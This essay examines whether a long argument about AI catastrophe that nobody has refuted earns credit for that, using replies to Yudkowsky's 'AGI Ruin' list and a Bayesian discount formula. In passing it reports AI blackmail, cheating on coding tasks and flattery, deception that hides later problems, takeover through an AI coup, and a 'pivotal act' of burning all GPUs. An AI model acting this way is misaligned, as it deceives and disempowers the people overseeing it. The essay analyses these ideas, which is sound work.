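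Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied to the book in November in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded the AI company Mechanize, and critics had told them that their work would destroy the world. They wrote that they wanted to answer, but that there was "no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that united people concerned about AI safety. They chose the book as the closest thing to a canonical case and complained that it did not set out its premises clearly. One of the book's three parts is a story about a fictional AI called Sable. The chapter with the main argument includes a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company.

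The book does not look like a Gish gallop, because its main claims depend on each other. A reader who rejects the claim about unintended preferences has little reason to accept the rest. The parables make the book longer without adding more points to answer, and they take little time to read, about nine minutes for 2,200 words at average speed. The critic's extra work is deciding what each parable is supposed to prove and whether the argument would hold without it.

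The closest thing to a gallop is in the book's online appendix, which lists six kinds of bad behaviour by AI systems, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and flattery, as evidence of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answered all six at once by saying that humans do these things too. Answering six examples took hardly more work than answering one, because they all supported the same claim. Whether this answer damages the argument depends on whether the argument needs the AI systems' preferences to be alien.

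Defenders disagreed about whether the argument needed its point about alien preferences. In the comments under a copy of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader who found the case for doom fairly convincing called the point a red herring, because an AI with any goals that don't fully capture what humanity wants would be dangerous, however human those goals were. Another commenter replied that this might be true of arguments for doom in general, but that Yudkowsky and Soares's own argument did rely on alien preferences, so removing the point produced a different argument. Barnett and colleagues could not have settled this disagreement by reading the book more carefully.

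The first reader also thought the critics should have answered the best version of the argument, drawing on several texts if necessary, as academics often do. When the other commenter asked which version was best, the reader mentioned Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Rob Miles's videos, summarised the argument in two sentences, and added that they were not the person to ask. This is better than a vague referral because a critic can respond to the summary. But the critic also has another book and an unspecified number of videos to get through, and the next defender might not accept them as the best version.

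Harms defended the book's brevity in a long reply to a different critic, a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. He called it a "101-level book", deliberately kept short, with further material online. That is a reasonable choice for a book aimed at the public. He agreed with the blogger that the book's argument does not depend on how fast AI takes off, and he pointed to a passage in the online material that argues that an AI's goals would be unpredictable without mentioning evolution. Barnett and colleagues spent much of their theoretical section attacking the comparison with evolution, so if Harms is right, they criticized something the argument does not need.

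He also said that the authors' pessimism came from years of looking for solutions without finding any, and that a non-expert who finished the book as pessimistic as they are would probably be making a mistake. A critic cannot refute that experience, because it is not in any text. Harms distinguishes it from the book's thesis, which is about what would happen, not how sure a reader should be. The distinction is fair, but it means a critic who wants to know why the authors are so confident will not find the full answer in the book.

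Barnett and colleagues showed that a critic can reply with manageable effort once they have settled on a text. Their essay is under 3,000 words, and it drew specific objections. Somebody reposted it on LessWrong, as *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, to comment on possible errors directly in the text. Barnett and colleagues' complaint that there is no standard argument therefore better explains why a reply may not persuade everyone than why nobody can write one. The defenders showed that a fuller case may exist, but in these exchanges none of them offered a single text and committed to standing by it, leaving the critic to find the best version.

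Harms's reply shows that defenders can waste effort in the same way. Harms spoke to the blogger, who agreed to a paraphrase of his argument. Harms then spent much of a section attacking the idea that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, would make AI safe. Another reader pointed out that the blogger was probably using the term loosely for current safety methods in general. Harms added a note that much of the section might fall flat.

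### Lists of objections to AI risk

Sceptics of AI risk can also write Gish gallops. One might claim that AI progress has stalled, that AI will soon be clever enough to make itself safe, that people can always switch it off, that machines can't want anything, and that companies exaggerate the danger to sell their products. The first two claims conflict, and the last could be true even if the danger were real. A reader could remove any of the claims without affecting the others. Answering them all might take a knowledgeable person an afternoon, and the sceptic could then make five more.

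The essay by Barnett and colleagues does better because it says plainly that their main complaint is the lack of empirical evidence, so a reader knows what would answer it. One forum commenter challenged their claim that training gives developers finer control than evolution had, arguing that the rules developers use to adjust a network are simple enough to fit in DNA. If the commenter is right, the essay loses a supporting argument, but its main complaint is unaffected. Two of its other points are hard to reconcile. Barnett and colleagues call the theory of alien preferences unfalsifiable, but also say that it would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone, which they thought people had rarely if ever observed. If the theory does predict that, evidence can count against it. They might answer that defenders reinterpret the theory whenever the evidence goes against them, but that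 is a complaint about the defenders rather than the theory.

Bentham's Bulldog made his reasoning easier to test by dividing it into five stages. He gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds the dangerous kind of AI, a 70% chance that ordinary training makes it safe, a 70% chance that better methods work if ordinary training fails, a 60% chance that people shut dangerous systems down after a near miss, and a 20% chance that AI could not defeat humanity anyway. Multiplying the chances that each safeguard fails gives a risk of 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%. A reader can see how much each stage contributes by removing it. Without the ordinary training stage, the risk rises to 8.6%, and without the better methods stage as well, it rises to 29%.

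Harms's main objection was that some of these stages were not really separate. The blogger gave nine numbered reasons why better methods would work, but had already used several of them, such as shaping the AI's drives with reinforcement learning, as reasons to expect ordinary training to work. The second stage matters only if ordinary training has failed, and in that case those reasons should count for much less. Harms suggested merging the two stages into one with a 91% chance of success. This leaves the arithmetic unchanged but makes clear that a single body of evidence about training has to justify the 91%. A critic who doubts that evidence can focus on it instead of answering all nine reasons separately.

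## Finding the disagreement that was never written up

Barnett and colleagues, Harms and Bentham's Bulldog all published their objections, so a reader can weigh them. But many people who reject a long argument publish nothing, or leave a few sentences somewhere hard to find. Someone who says no refutation exists may just not have found one in the places they checked.

### Where to look

Comment threads are the best place to start looking. A critic who would need forty hours to write a self-contained essay may be able to make the same objection in a comment in ten minutes, because everyone in the thread has just read the argument. People who come to the argument later, or read a copy on another site with its own thread, will probably never see the comment.

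Partial replies are easy to overlook because their titles and conclusions often show no sign of disagreement. Haggstrom put his objection about feedback loops in a book review that leaned towards Yudkowsky overall, so somebody looking for Yudkowsky's critics would have had little reason to open it.

Surveys can show how many people disagree but rarely why, and they can also hide disagreement. A LessWrong writer pointed out that two people may give the same probability of doom and mean different things by it. One expects company bosses to use AI to centralise power and get rid of everyone they no longer need, while the other expects an AI to improve itself to godlike ability in a day and kill everyone the next. A survey would count them as agreeing even if each completely rejected the other's argument.

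Some critics stop replying without conceding anything, as Temple's first critic did. Someone who skims such a thread may assume that whoever wrote last was right, so it is worth checking whether anyone answered the critic's last objection.

The most direct method is to ask people who are likely to disagree. *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from the research group AI Impacts, is an example. Hanson thought that people concerned about AI risk engage too little with their critics, and he wanted to know, for instance, what percentage of the people who agree with them that the risk is big do so for the same reasons. Years earlier, when MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute, a LessWrong user had wondered whether most experts didn't write detailed criticism because they thought it wasn't worth the effort. The user planned to write to some of them and ask, "if I'm not too lazy", and had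 one reply so far. An expert who answers "I think it's wrong, but I don't have time to explain" hasn't refuted anything, but the person asking learns that the expert's silence was not agreement.

### Yudkowsky's list of 43 reasons

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly an AI that can do most kinds of thinking at least as well as people. The list gives three preliminary points, numbered −3 to −1, and then 43 numbered reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. It is probably about 9,000 words long and takes less than forty minutes to read at average speed.

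Yudkowsky apologised for the form of his list. He had "several times failed to write up a well-organized list", partly because people wanted him to address different points first, and some were loudly upset when he didn't. He settled for what he called a poorly organised list of individual rants because the alternative was to publish nothing. He too found a well-organised version too much work, so his critics had to respond to the list as it was.

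In the list, Yudkowsky also assumes that readers accept two ideas from his earlier writing, and he tells those who don't to find another introduction. One, orthogonality, is that a mind of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. The other, instrumental convergence, is that minds with very different goals have the same reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

Yudkowsky's central claim, as in his later book with Soares, is that developers get only one chance to make a dangerously capable AI safe. He argues that they will also have little time, because five other groups will be able to build such an AI within two years of the first. He concludes that somebody must use a powerful AI for a "pivotal act" that stops everybody else from building a dangerous one. His example is burning all GPUs, the chips that run AI systems, which he calls a mild overestimate of what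 is needed. An AI able to do this would itself be dangerous.

Most of the remaining points explain why nobody knows how to make such an AI safe. For example, developers can train it only in conditions where mistakes aren't fatal, but the results need to hold in conditions where mistakes are fatal. The last seven points are about the people working on AI safety. Yudkowsky thinks few of them are doing anything useful. Some points are steps in the main argument, while others answer a particular hope that some readers have. The numbering doesn't show which are which, and a critic who refutes one of the second kind may leave the main argument untouched.

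### The replies from 2022 to 2026

Two weeks after the list appeared, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He had already argued with Yudkowsky about some of these questions. He described the post as "not exhaustive" and written in the same rambling style as the list. It begins with 19 agreements, some of them substantial. For example, Christiano thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. The post then lists more than twenty disagreements, which he describes as "mostly stated without argument".

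Christiano agrees that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he objects that Yudkowsky wrongly infers from this that they can't learn anything from earlier experiments and failures. He also rejects the idea of a pivotal act, arguing that safe AI systems could reduce the danger by speeding up safety research and demonstrating the risk convincingly, without any single action having to be decisive.

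Some of Christiano's objections concern individual points. In point 13 Yudkowsky argues that many problems won't appear until AI systems are dangerous. His example is deception, where an AI pretends to be safe. He reasons that if deception is about average in how early it appears, half the problems will first appear after it does. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, everyone dies anyway, and if they succeed, they can go on to study the other problems, so the fact that deception hides those problems has little effect on the overall odds. He also thinks natural selection is a weak analogy for training an AI, because developers can shape the training deliberately. He considers animal breeding a closer comparison, and thinks humans bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly.

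Christiano's main complaint is overconfidence. He thinks many of the points are roughly right but too sloppy to support a chain of several inferences. He agrees that AI may well destroy humanity's control over its future. If his objections are correct, they remove much of the support for the stronger conclusion that this is nearly certain on the present course. But he gives few arguments for them, so a reader can't easily check them.

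Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter that often covers AI, replied at around the same time in *On AGI Ruin*. He doesn't work in AI safety and had not planned to reply, because he was afraid of making stupid errors and wasting people's time. Anonymous sponsors paid for his time, and he took their offer as a sign that the reply was worth writing.

Mowshowitz answered the points in turn, several of them with little more than "Yes, obviously". He also reduced the list to ten claims, ending with doom. He fully agreed with five of the ten and mostly agreed with three more. Yudkowsky hadn't stated one of the five, that most attempts at AI safety end up making AI more capable, but Mowshowitz thought it followed from the list. He found the claim about time least convincing, though he considered it important to the argument. He saw no reason to be confident that five other groups would catch up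 within two years, since the leading group might have an insight that it could keep secret, or might be much more competent. People have often taken a long time to make discoveries that anyone could have made.

Mowshowitz still thought the probability of doom would be unacceptable even if all his doubts were justified. He also wished that Yudkowsky had shown which points depended on which others, and wanted somebody else to write a properly organised version without the rants. A writer who had been citing the list but found it rather long later partly did this in a ten-point statement of "the basics".

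By August, alignment researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had published their own responses to each point on the list. Lawsen (2022), who isn't an alignment researcher, borrowed their format in *Thoughts on 'List of Lethalities'*. To limit the work, he wrote his responses roughly as he would write tweets, with minimal editing. He skipped the last section because the comments under the list already covered most of what he thought about it.

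Lawsen agreed with many points, though often less confidently than Yudkowsky. He called point 26 the worst so far. In it, Yudkowsky says that knowing a medium-strength AI is planning to kill us doesn't tell anyone how to build a stronger one that isn't. Lawsen replied that nobody sensible plans to discover this and then wait for a competitor to build something else, and that proof of such a plan might persuade companies and governments to stop. He also disagreed about how suddenly AI would become much more capable, but said explaining why would take a whole post. At the end he wrote that arguments like these often took him past 50% confidence, but the further reasons people gave him didn't take him any higher.

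Quintin Pope published a critique of Yudkowsky's case in 2023, and *My disagreements with "AGI ruin"* (Noosphere89, September 2024) responded directly to the list. Noosphere89 had first posted the response as a comment, then edited it into a post after another user suggested how to format it. Without that suggestion, the disagreement might have stayed in the comments.

In 2026 a LessWrong user reread the list and the replies from the time to see how it had held up after four years of progress. The reviewer, who wasn't an alignment researcher but asked better-informed people for feedback, went through the points one by one and agreed with most of them. One disagreement was with point 8, where Yudkowsky says that the methods an AI learns for problems we want it to solve readily carry over to problems we don't. The reviewer answered that companies spend billions of dollars on training for particular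 tasks, and that their models improve at those tasks much faster than at everything else.

The reviewer also thought that Yudkowsky's argument relied mostly on phrases such as "sufficiently powerful", while Christiano had described something that could be checked. Christiano expected AI systems to learn smaller tasks with quick feedback and then combine those abilities in large projects, working with people at first. The reviewer found that this described the models of 2026 well, and was much more impressed by Christiano.

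The comments under the reassessment show how much further work a reply can create. One commenter argued that software engineering, where AI has improved fastest, is the kind of ability that people worried about safety would prefer it not to have. In the exchange that followed, the reviewer admitted misdescribing Yudkowsky's argument in a comment, though not in the essay. After another objection, the reviewer agreed to remove a section because it was too hard to explain why the argument seemed weak. A third commenter warned that safety methods could appear to work on several models in a row and then fail badly on the next. If so, the models of spring 2026 are poor evidence about Yudkowsky's predictions, which are mostly about more powerful models.

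The reviewer did not think the list had received a direct response since 2022, but Noosphere89 had published one on the same site in 2024, with the list's name in its title. The reviewer had read several replies and consulted other people, so missing it was hardly careless. An objection whose title doesn't mention the argument is even easier to miss.

### The comments under Christiano's reply

A mathematics graduate student who was moving into alignment research commented under Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that he had privately written his own list of disagreements with Yudkowsky. About ten of his points matched Christiano's. He also made a few that Christiano had not, including that companies might have to solve some safety problems before they could sell their products, since nobody can deploy a smart power grid that keeps doing unsafe things. This contradicted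 both Yudkowsky and Christiano. The overlap suggests that many of the objections occurred naturally to people who knew the subject, although the student and Christiano may have picked them up in the same discussions.

Yudkowsky asked the student why he had kept the list private. He gave his reasons in order of importance, and said he was trying to give the true ones rather than those that made him look good. Turning his notes into a proper post would have taken a lot of effort, which he had decided wasn't worth it. He also had no reputation in the field and was afraid that people would take him for a self-impressed newcomer, which mattered more because he was changing careers. He had expected somebody better known to write a better rebuttal, as Christiano then did. He was also anxious about posting in general, and angry enough with the list to worry that it would show. A very minor reason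 was that he had thought of inviting Yudkowsky to guest-lecture in a course he was going to teach at Harvard, and didn't want Yudkowsky to know him as the man who wrote the angry list.

Yudkowsky suspected that people who kept such lists private were afraid of more than his reaction. Other commenters partly agreed, though some blamed him for setting the tone. One said that people who disagreed with him or other prominent users had to meet a higher standard than those who agreed, and so held more back. Another said they had questions and criticisms about his views that they would never post on LessWrong. Both posted these complaints, but other people may have been too discouraged to do even that.

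Another commenter thought they understood Yudkowsky's list pretty well and disagreed with it in multiple places. They hadn't written up the disagreements because they didn't expect doing so to be particularly useful. Their main objection was that Yudkowsky had a mistaken picture of how a learning system comes to have values. Their other objections made sense only to readers who understood an alternative picture, which the commenter hadn't yet explained properly. They linked to an early draft and asked readers not to reject a good idea because the draft explained it badly.

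A participant in the same discussion had a document on a similar idea, shard theory, in which a learner comes to value the things it was thinking about when it was rewarded. This person had not made it public because they feared that a poor first explanation would make people resist a better one later. The document had made sense to perhaps ten people, while most readers had misunderstood something early on and stopped. Critics like these have to learn the defenders' vocabulary and then teach them a new one. They have more to write than someone who disputes a single premise, and their objection may also be more important.

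Some critics may keep quiet because they think their idea is dangerous to publish. Mowshowitz wrote that if he thought of a pivotal act that would work, he would not write about it, so the lack of public suggestions didn't persuade him that none existed. Lawsen said he would be careful about sharing his ideas for making some problems appear before AI systems become dangerous. Public silence is therefore weakest as evidence for claims like Yudkowsky's that nobody has found an easier pivotal act.

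### Why thorough rebuttals are rare

One explanation is that outsiders rarely learn a small group's vocabulary, so they object in general terms. *Against jargon* (2017) supports part of this explanation. It argues that new terms can alienate people outside a community and make discussion with them harder, though the terms are sometimes worth using anyway, as in mathematics. A reader commenting on *Sapir-Whorf for Rationalists* suspected that communities with many terms of their own are often unhealthy, perhaps because the terms put off potential critics. The reader acknowledged that this was "pure handwaving" without data, and allowed that people put off by jargon might have had less to contribute.

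Yudkowsky's list is a fair test of this idea. He uses phrases such as "high cognitive power" because he thinks most people hear "smart" as a word about status. Even readers who knew his work well sometimes got lost. Lawsen couldn't tell what two of the points were responding to, and the 2026 reviewer said one was beyond their expertise. An outsider would have more trouble. In a discussion from the Singularity Institute years, Yudkowsky said he felt very little need to explain why someone who hadn't read his arguments might disagree with him. This saves a defender time but excludes most of the people who might disagree.

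Ignorance of the vocabulary doesn't explain every general objection, though. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson compares AIs to both workers and machines, and says most fears about them make sense in economic terms. To the expected reply that AI is too different for this, he answers that economic theory is robust because most of it already concerns abstract agents who always make the best possible move. Hanson knows Yudkowsky's terms well after debating him at length in 2008, so he evidently uses economics because he prefers it. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* also makes a general objection, questioning how much weight readers should give Yudkowsky's forecasts when he has a record of dramatic and apparently overconfident predictions. This matters to anyone who believes the list because Yudkowsky wrote it, and a critic can argue it without answering any of the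 43 points.

Potential critics may also have stayed silent because they mostly agree. Christiano's 19 agreements and the reviewer's ticks suggest that this explains some of the silence. Mowshowitz is the most interesting case because he would have stayed silent if nobody had paid him. When he did write, he agreed with most of the list but had serious doubts about one important claim. Anyone who had taken his silence for agreement would have been mostly right but would have missed those doubts. He is only one person, though, and the sponsors may have chosen him because they liked his earlier writing.

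Experts may also think that the case is too weak to answer. In the LessWrong post *Why don't most AI researcher engage with Less Wrong*, a user reported that, according to his or her girlfriend, researchers at a major machine learning conference never mentioned the ideas of Yudkowsky and MIRI, even to attack or disprove them. This could mean contempt, but the researchers may also have been unaware of the ideas or busy with other work. Those who expect catastrophe also dismiss some arguments without a full reply. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter complained that Christiano had read an outsider's work only lightly before calling it "crankery". The outsider was arguing that AGI can never stay safe in the long term, an even more pessimistic view than Yudkowsky's. Christiano may well have been right, but someone could now truthfully say that he never refuted the argument.

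Lack of reward has the most direct evidence. The student put the effort of writing first among his reasons, ahead of any fear of how people would react, and Mowshowitz wrote only after somebody paid him. Both already followed the subject closely, so their cases are weak evidence about the researchers at that conference. People's explanations of their own silence are also not always reliable, though the student's were unflattering enough to be believable. He had known about ten of Christiano's objections before Christiano published them, and had expected somebody better known to do the work. If Christiano had also left it to someone else, both lists might have stayed private.

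## How much an argument's unrefuted status is worth

The student's private list and Mowshowitz's paid reply show that objections can exist without being published. So a reader who hears that nobody has refuted an argument has to ask how likely a refutation would be if the argument were flawed. A short formula turns an estimate of that chance into a change in confidence, and the change is often tiny.

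### Exposure and the discount formula

For a flaw to become public, a qualified critic has to engage with the argument, find the flaw, and publish it somewhere the reader would see it. Exposure, *x*, is the chance that all three happen. If a critic has a 5% chance of engaging, a 60% chance of then finding the flaw, and a 50% chance of then publishing it where the reader would see it, exposure is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.015.

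Historians have a similar problem when a source doesn't mention an event. Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence* describes a method that the philosopher Timothy McGrew published in 2014. McGrew estimates the chances that the author would have noticed the event, that he would have recorded it if he noticed it, and that the record would have survived and be known to historians. If all three chances are 0.9, the author's silence raises the probability that the event never happened from 50% to 79%. If all three are 0.67, the probability rises to less than 60%, although each step was more likely than not.

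Sound arguments can also draw objections that look like refutations, with probability *q*. An argument is sound here if it has no flaw that would remove its support for its conclusion.

Suppose a reader considers 1,000 long arguments and expects 300 to be sound and 700 to be flawed. Suppose also that nobody publishes a convincing but mistaken refutation, so *q* is zero and all 300 sound arguments stay unrefuted. With an exposure of 0.015, critics refute 1.5% of the flawed arguments, or 10.5 on average, and leave 689.5. Of the 989.5 arguments that remain unrefuted, 300 are sound, which is 30.3%, barely more than the 30% the reader started with.

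In general, a share 1 − *q* of the sound arguments stays unrefuted, and a share 1 − *x* of the flawed ones. The odds of soundness, which are the number of sound arguments divided by the number of flawed ones, were 300 to 700 at the start. Among the unrefuted arguments they are 300 × (1 − *q*) to 700 × (1 − *x*). Silence therefore multiplies the odds by

(1 − *q*) / (1 − *x*).

The table applies this to four cases. All the inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often critics engage with long arguments about AI, find their flaws or publish what they find.

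| Case | *x* | *q* | Odds multiplied by | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One critic, unlikely to engage (0.05 × 0.6 × 0.5) | 0.015 | 0 | 1.015 | 30.3% |
| Twenty such critics, independent of each other | 0.261 | 0 | 1.35 | 36.7% |
| Well-examined argument (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9) | 0.648 | 0 | 2.84 | 54.9% |
| One unlikely critic, with some mistaken refutations | 0.015 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 28.1% |

In the second case, the chance that all twenty critics miss a flaw or stay silent about it is 0.985²⁰, or 0.739, so the chance that at least one exposes it is 0.261. It would take about 70 such critics to match the well-examined argument's chance of exposure.

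### Which input matters most

In the first case, the chance of engagement matters most. Raising it from 5% to 90%, with the other two inputs unchanged, would lift the result from 30.3% to 37.0%. Making the critic certain to find any flaw instead would lift it only to 30.5%. Making the critic certain to publish the flaw as well would lift it only to 31.1%, because exposure can't exceed the chance that somebody engages.

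The reader's starting point matters more than any of these. Someone who began at 70% would end at 70.3%, so two readers who disagreed before learning that nobody had refuted the argument would disagree about as much afterwards.

Evidence of engagement is therefore worth looking for, because a report from one careful critic can be stronger evidence than silence from twenty people who probably never read the argument. If the reader learns that one qualified critic worked through the whole argument and then published nothing, exposure rises from 0.015 to 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, and the result rises from 30.3% to 38.0%. If the critic publicly reports having looked for flaws and found none, the reader no longer has to allow for the chance that the critic found one and kept quiet. Exposure is then 0.6 and the result is 51.7%, provided the reader trusts the report.

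The last case in the table is the only one in which silence counts against an argument. This happens whenever *q* is larger than *x*, meaning a sound argument is more likely to draw an apparent refutation than a flawed one is to draw a real one. That could happen if critics save their effort for arguments they take seriously. But flawed arguments can draw mistaken objections too, which the simple formula leaves out. If critics made convincing mistakes about sound and flawed arguments equally often, the factor of 0.9 would apply to both groups and cancel, and the result would go back to 30.3%. Anyone who treats silence as a bad sign therefore needs a reason to think critics prefer to attack the better arguments.

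The lack of a refutation affects confidence in the conclusion even less than confidence in the argument, because a sound informal argument does not guarantee its conclusion and a flawed one may have a true conclusion. Suppose a reader would be 90% confident of the conclusion if the argument were sound, and 10% confident without the argument. If the argument has a 30% chance of being sound, the reader is 34% confident. The lack of a refutation raises this to 34.3% if a critic was unlikely to write one, and to 53.9% if the argument was well examined.

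### Arguments from ignorance

Logic textbooks have long treated "nobody has proved it false, so it is true" as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. The cognitive psychologists Mike Oaksford and Ulrike Hahn argue in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (2004) that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. In *The rationality of informal argumentation* (2007), the fullest statement of their theory, they argue that the strength of many such "fallacies" depends on their content.

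Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, compare two arguments of this kind. One says that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't, and the other that a drug is safe because nobody has found any side effects. The second can be a good argument if people have tested the drug properly. Its strength depends on how likely the drug was to be toxic before testing, the test's sensitivity (the chance that it would show a toxic effect if the drug were toxic) and its selectivity (the chance that it would show none if the drug were harmless). The discount formula is the same calculation with "flawed" in place of "toxic", exposure as the sensitivity and 1 − *q* as the selectivity. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, say that the ghost argument is so weak because people doubt that any test would detect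 ghosts and think ghosts unlikely to begin with.

Such inferences are safe under what computer scientists call the closed world assumption. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* explains that a program using this assumption treats its failure to prove a statement as proof that the statement is false, on the grounds that it would have found a proof if one were available. A railway timetable is close to a closed world because it should list every stop, so if it doesn't list Hatfield, the train doesn't stop there. Hahn and colleagues point out that closure can be a matter of degree. Suppose someone organising a staff picnic says that Smith hasn't said he's not coming. This shows that Smith is coming if everybody has replied to the invitation, but is no evidence either way if nobody has. In between, its value as evidence grows with the number of replies.

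An organiser who asks for refutations can count the replies, but someone who says that nobody has refuted an argument about AI usually can't count how many people looked for a flaw. The number of readers is a poor substitute, since most readers don't check the premises.

People seem to take account of how reliable a source or record is when somebody points it out. Hahn and colleagues gave 73 students and staff short dialogues in which one person tried to make another more certain of something, and asked them to rate from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should be. Arguments from a reliable source, such as a research body, averaged 5.58, and those from an unreliable one, such as passers-by interviewed on television, averaged 3.21. Positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27, a much smaller difference. In a second experiment, 72 students rated inferences about what a record left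 out. They gave an average of 6.16 to the inference that a book is on the library shelf because the catalogue doesn't say it isn't, which has the same form as the ghost argument. They gave 4.0 to the inference that a book isn't there because the catalogue doesn't say it is. These volunteers were judging familiar kinds of records, but a reader of a 600,000-word collection has to work out without such help how much the lack of a refutation shows.

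Hahn and colleagues also criticise the idea that arguments from ignorance fail because they shift the burden of proof. They think this labels the weak cases without explaining why they are weak. People arguing about AI often say that the other side has the burden, either because it makes the extraordinary claim or because it wants to build something dangerous. That may be a good reason to ask one side to act first or to produce more evidence, but it doesn't change how likely it is that someone would have found a flaw if there were one.

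Silence from someone who knows a subject is stronger evidence than silence from someone who doesn't. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, tested this with a fictional student applying to study mathematics. Participants who read that his maths teacher called him punctual and said he always did his best to look smart lowered their ratings of whether the university should accept him, apparently because they thought the teacher would have mentioned any talent for mathematics. The same words from a tutor who met him once a term had no reliable effect. A critic who has never read an argument about AI is like the tutor. An expert who is sympathetic to the argument and recommends it as thought-provoking, but doesn't say it is right, is more like the teacher.

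### A high refutation cost is not a flaw

A critic who would need between 72 and 280 hours to answer a book-length case is unlikely to start, so the time needed mainly lowers the chance that anyone tries. As exposure falls towards zero, the multiplier falls towards one, and the lack of a refutation becomes almost no evidence of whether the argument is sound. The multiplier doesn't fall below one unless *q* is larger than *x*. If nobody has checked an argument because it is too long, a sceptic therefore can't count that against it, and the argument is as likely to be sound as the reader thought before asking about refutations.

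A long argument often has more necessary premises, any of which could be false, so a reader should start with a lower estimate of the probability that it is sound. A reader who then lowers that estimate again because nobody has replied counts the same reason for doubt twice.

A revised argument has also had less scrutiny. If an author rewrites a premise after an objection, critics have had no time to examine the new version, however long they spent on the old one. The fact that nobody has refuted the revised argument is therefore worth very little in the week after the revision.

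### Critics who share assumptions

The calculation for twenty critics assumed they were independent, but most people who know the literature on AI catastrophe well have read the same texts and talked to each other. If the flaw is in something they all take for granted, the twentieth critic is no more likely to see it than the first.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that none of the twenty critics could see the flaw, and that otherwise each has the same 1.5% chance of finding it as before. Exposure then halves to 0.13, and the reader's estimate drops from 36.7% to 33.0%. Adding critics of the same kind can never bring exposure above 0.5, so even a thousand of them could raise the estimate only to 46.2%. Adding one critic from a different background can raise it more than adding hundreds from the same group.

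In *Too good to be true* (2016), Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues studied a more general version of the problem. They found that a long run of observations that all support a hypothesis could make people less confident in it, if there was a small chance that something had gone wrong with the whole process. Fallible witnesses should sometimes disagree, for example, so if a very large number all agree, the procedure may have steered them. In one of their cases, certain analyses of the tests cryptographers use to check whether a number is prime had underestimated the rate of false negatives by as much as a factor of 2<sup>80</sup>.

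Thousands of readers of a long essay should produce at least some bad objections. If there are no objections, probably few people read it closely, or something discouraged them from replying. Some bad objections and a few good partial ones, as in the replies to Yudkowsky's list, are better evidence that people have looked for flaws.

The same applies to sceptics. Economists who expect AI to behave like earlier technologies may accept one another's papers because they share that expectation, and their failure to find a flaw would then be weak evidence that there isn't one.

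### Unanswered rebuttals

A rebuttal can be flawed too. Its exposure is the chance that a defender of the original argument engages with it, finds the mistake and publishes an answer the reader would see. If the chances of these three steps are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, each given the one before, a flawed rebuttal's exposure is about 0.19. A reader who gave the rebuttal an even chance of being right should then raise that chance only to 55% when nobody has answered it.

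How much scrutiny a rebuttal has received depends on who noticed it. When Christiano replied to Yudkowsky's list, the people best placed to answer him read the reply, and Yudkowsky took part in the comments. If nobody has found a good answer to one of Christiano's points, that is some evidence for it. Even the 2026 reviewer missed Noosphere89's reply, so the lack of an answer to one of its points is much weaker evidence, although the point may be just as good.

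Secular Frontier's *Is Empathy Just Another Feeling That Can Be Suppressed* (2014) describes an extreme case from another field. The blogger Barry Arrington had published an objection to metaphysical naturalism, roughly the view that nothing supernatural exists. After more than three months without a serious response, he concluded that there was no good answer. The naturalist who replied in the post had never heard of his objection and thought many others probably hadn't either.

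Defenders may also leave rebuttals unanswered because an objection can take more space to answer than to make. In 1799 the clergyman Henry Kett complained that it was easy to fit a multitude of objections into a small volume and "absolutely impossible to answer them within the same compass". Someone defending a long argument about AI against twenty short objections has the same problem as a critic facing twenty short assertions, and may answer only the two most popular. The lack of answers to the other eighteen is then weak evidence against the argument, just as the lack of a refutation is weak evidence for it.

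Readers who apply the discount to only one side will reach the wrong answer. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, prove that, under certain conditions, having found no good argument for a hypothesis is a reason to believe it less. One condition is that people are more likely to have found an argument when more arguments exist, which fails if nobody has been looking. The same proof works for the opposite hypothesis, and Eva and Hartmann say that someone who notices the missing arguments on one side and ignores those missing on the other is usually guilty of "selective epistemic vision".

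Suppose one argument concludes that AI will probably cause a catastrophe and another concludes that it won't. At most one is sound, the reader gives each a 30% chance of being sound, and nobody has refuted either. If both have an exposure of 0.015, each rises to 30.2%. If both have an exposure of 0.648, each rises to 40.5%. If the first has an exposure of 0.648 and the second only 0.015, the first rises to 54.7% and the second falls to 19.6%. The second falls because the first has remained unrefuted despite greater exposure. The results would be reversed if the second had the higher exposure.

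### Defensible ranges and verbal grades

The inputs to this calculation are guesses. Nobody knows whether a given critic has a 5% or a 15% chance of engaging, so a figure such as 30.3% may seem more precise than it is. The calculation can still be useful if its conclusion holds for every reasonable guess.

For an obscure essay, someone might put the chance that a qualified critic engages anywhere between 1% and 30%, the chance of finding the flaw between 30% and 80%, and the chance of publishing it where the reader would see it between 50% and 90%. The result is then between 30.0% and 35.3%, so silence about an obscure essay is weak evidence whichever figures the reader picks. If the reader knows a qualified critic has engaged, the other two ranges give a result between 33.5% and 60.5%, which is too wide for a single number to be worth much.

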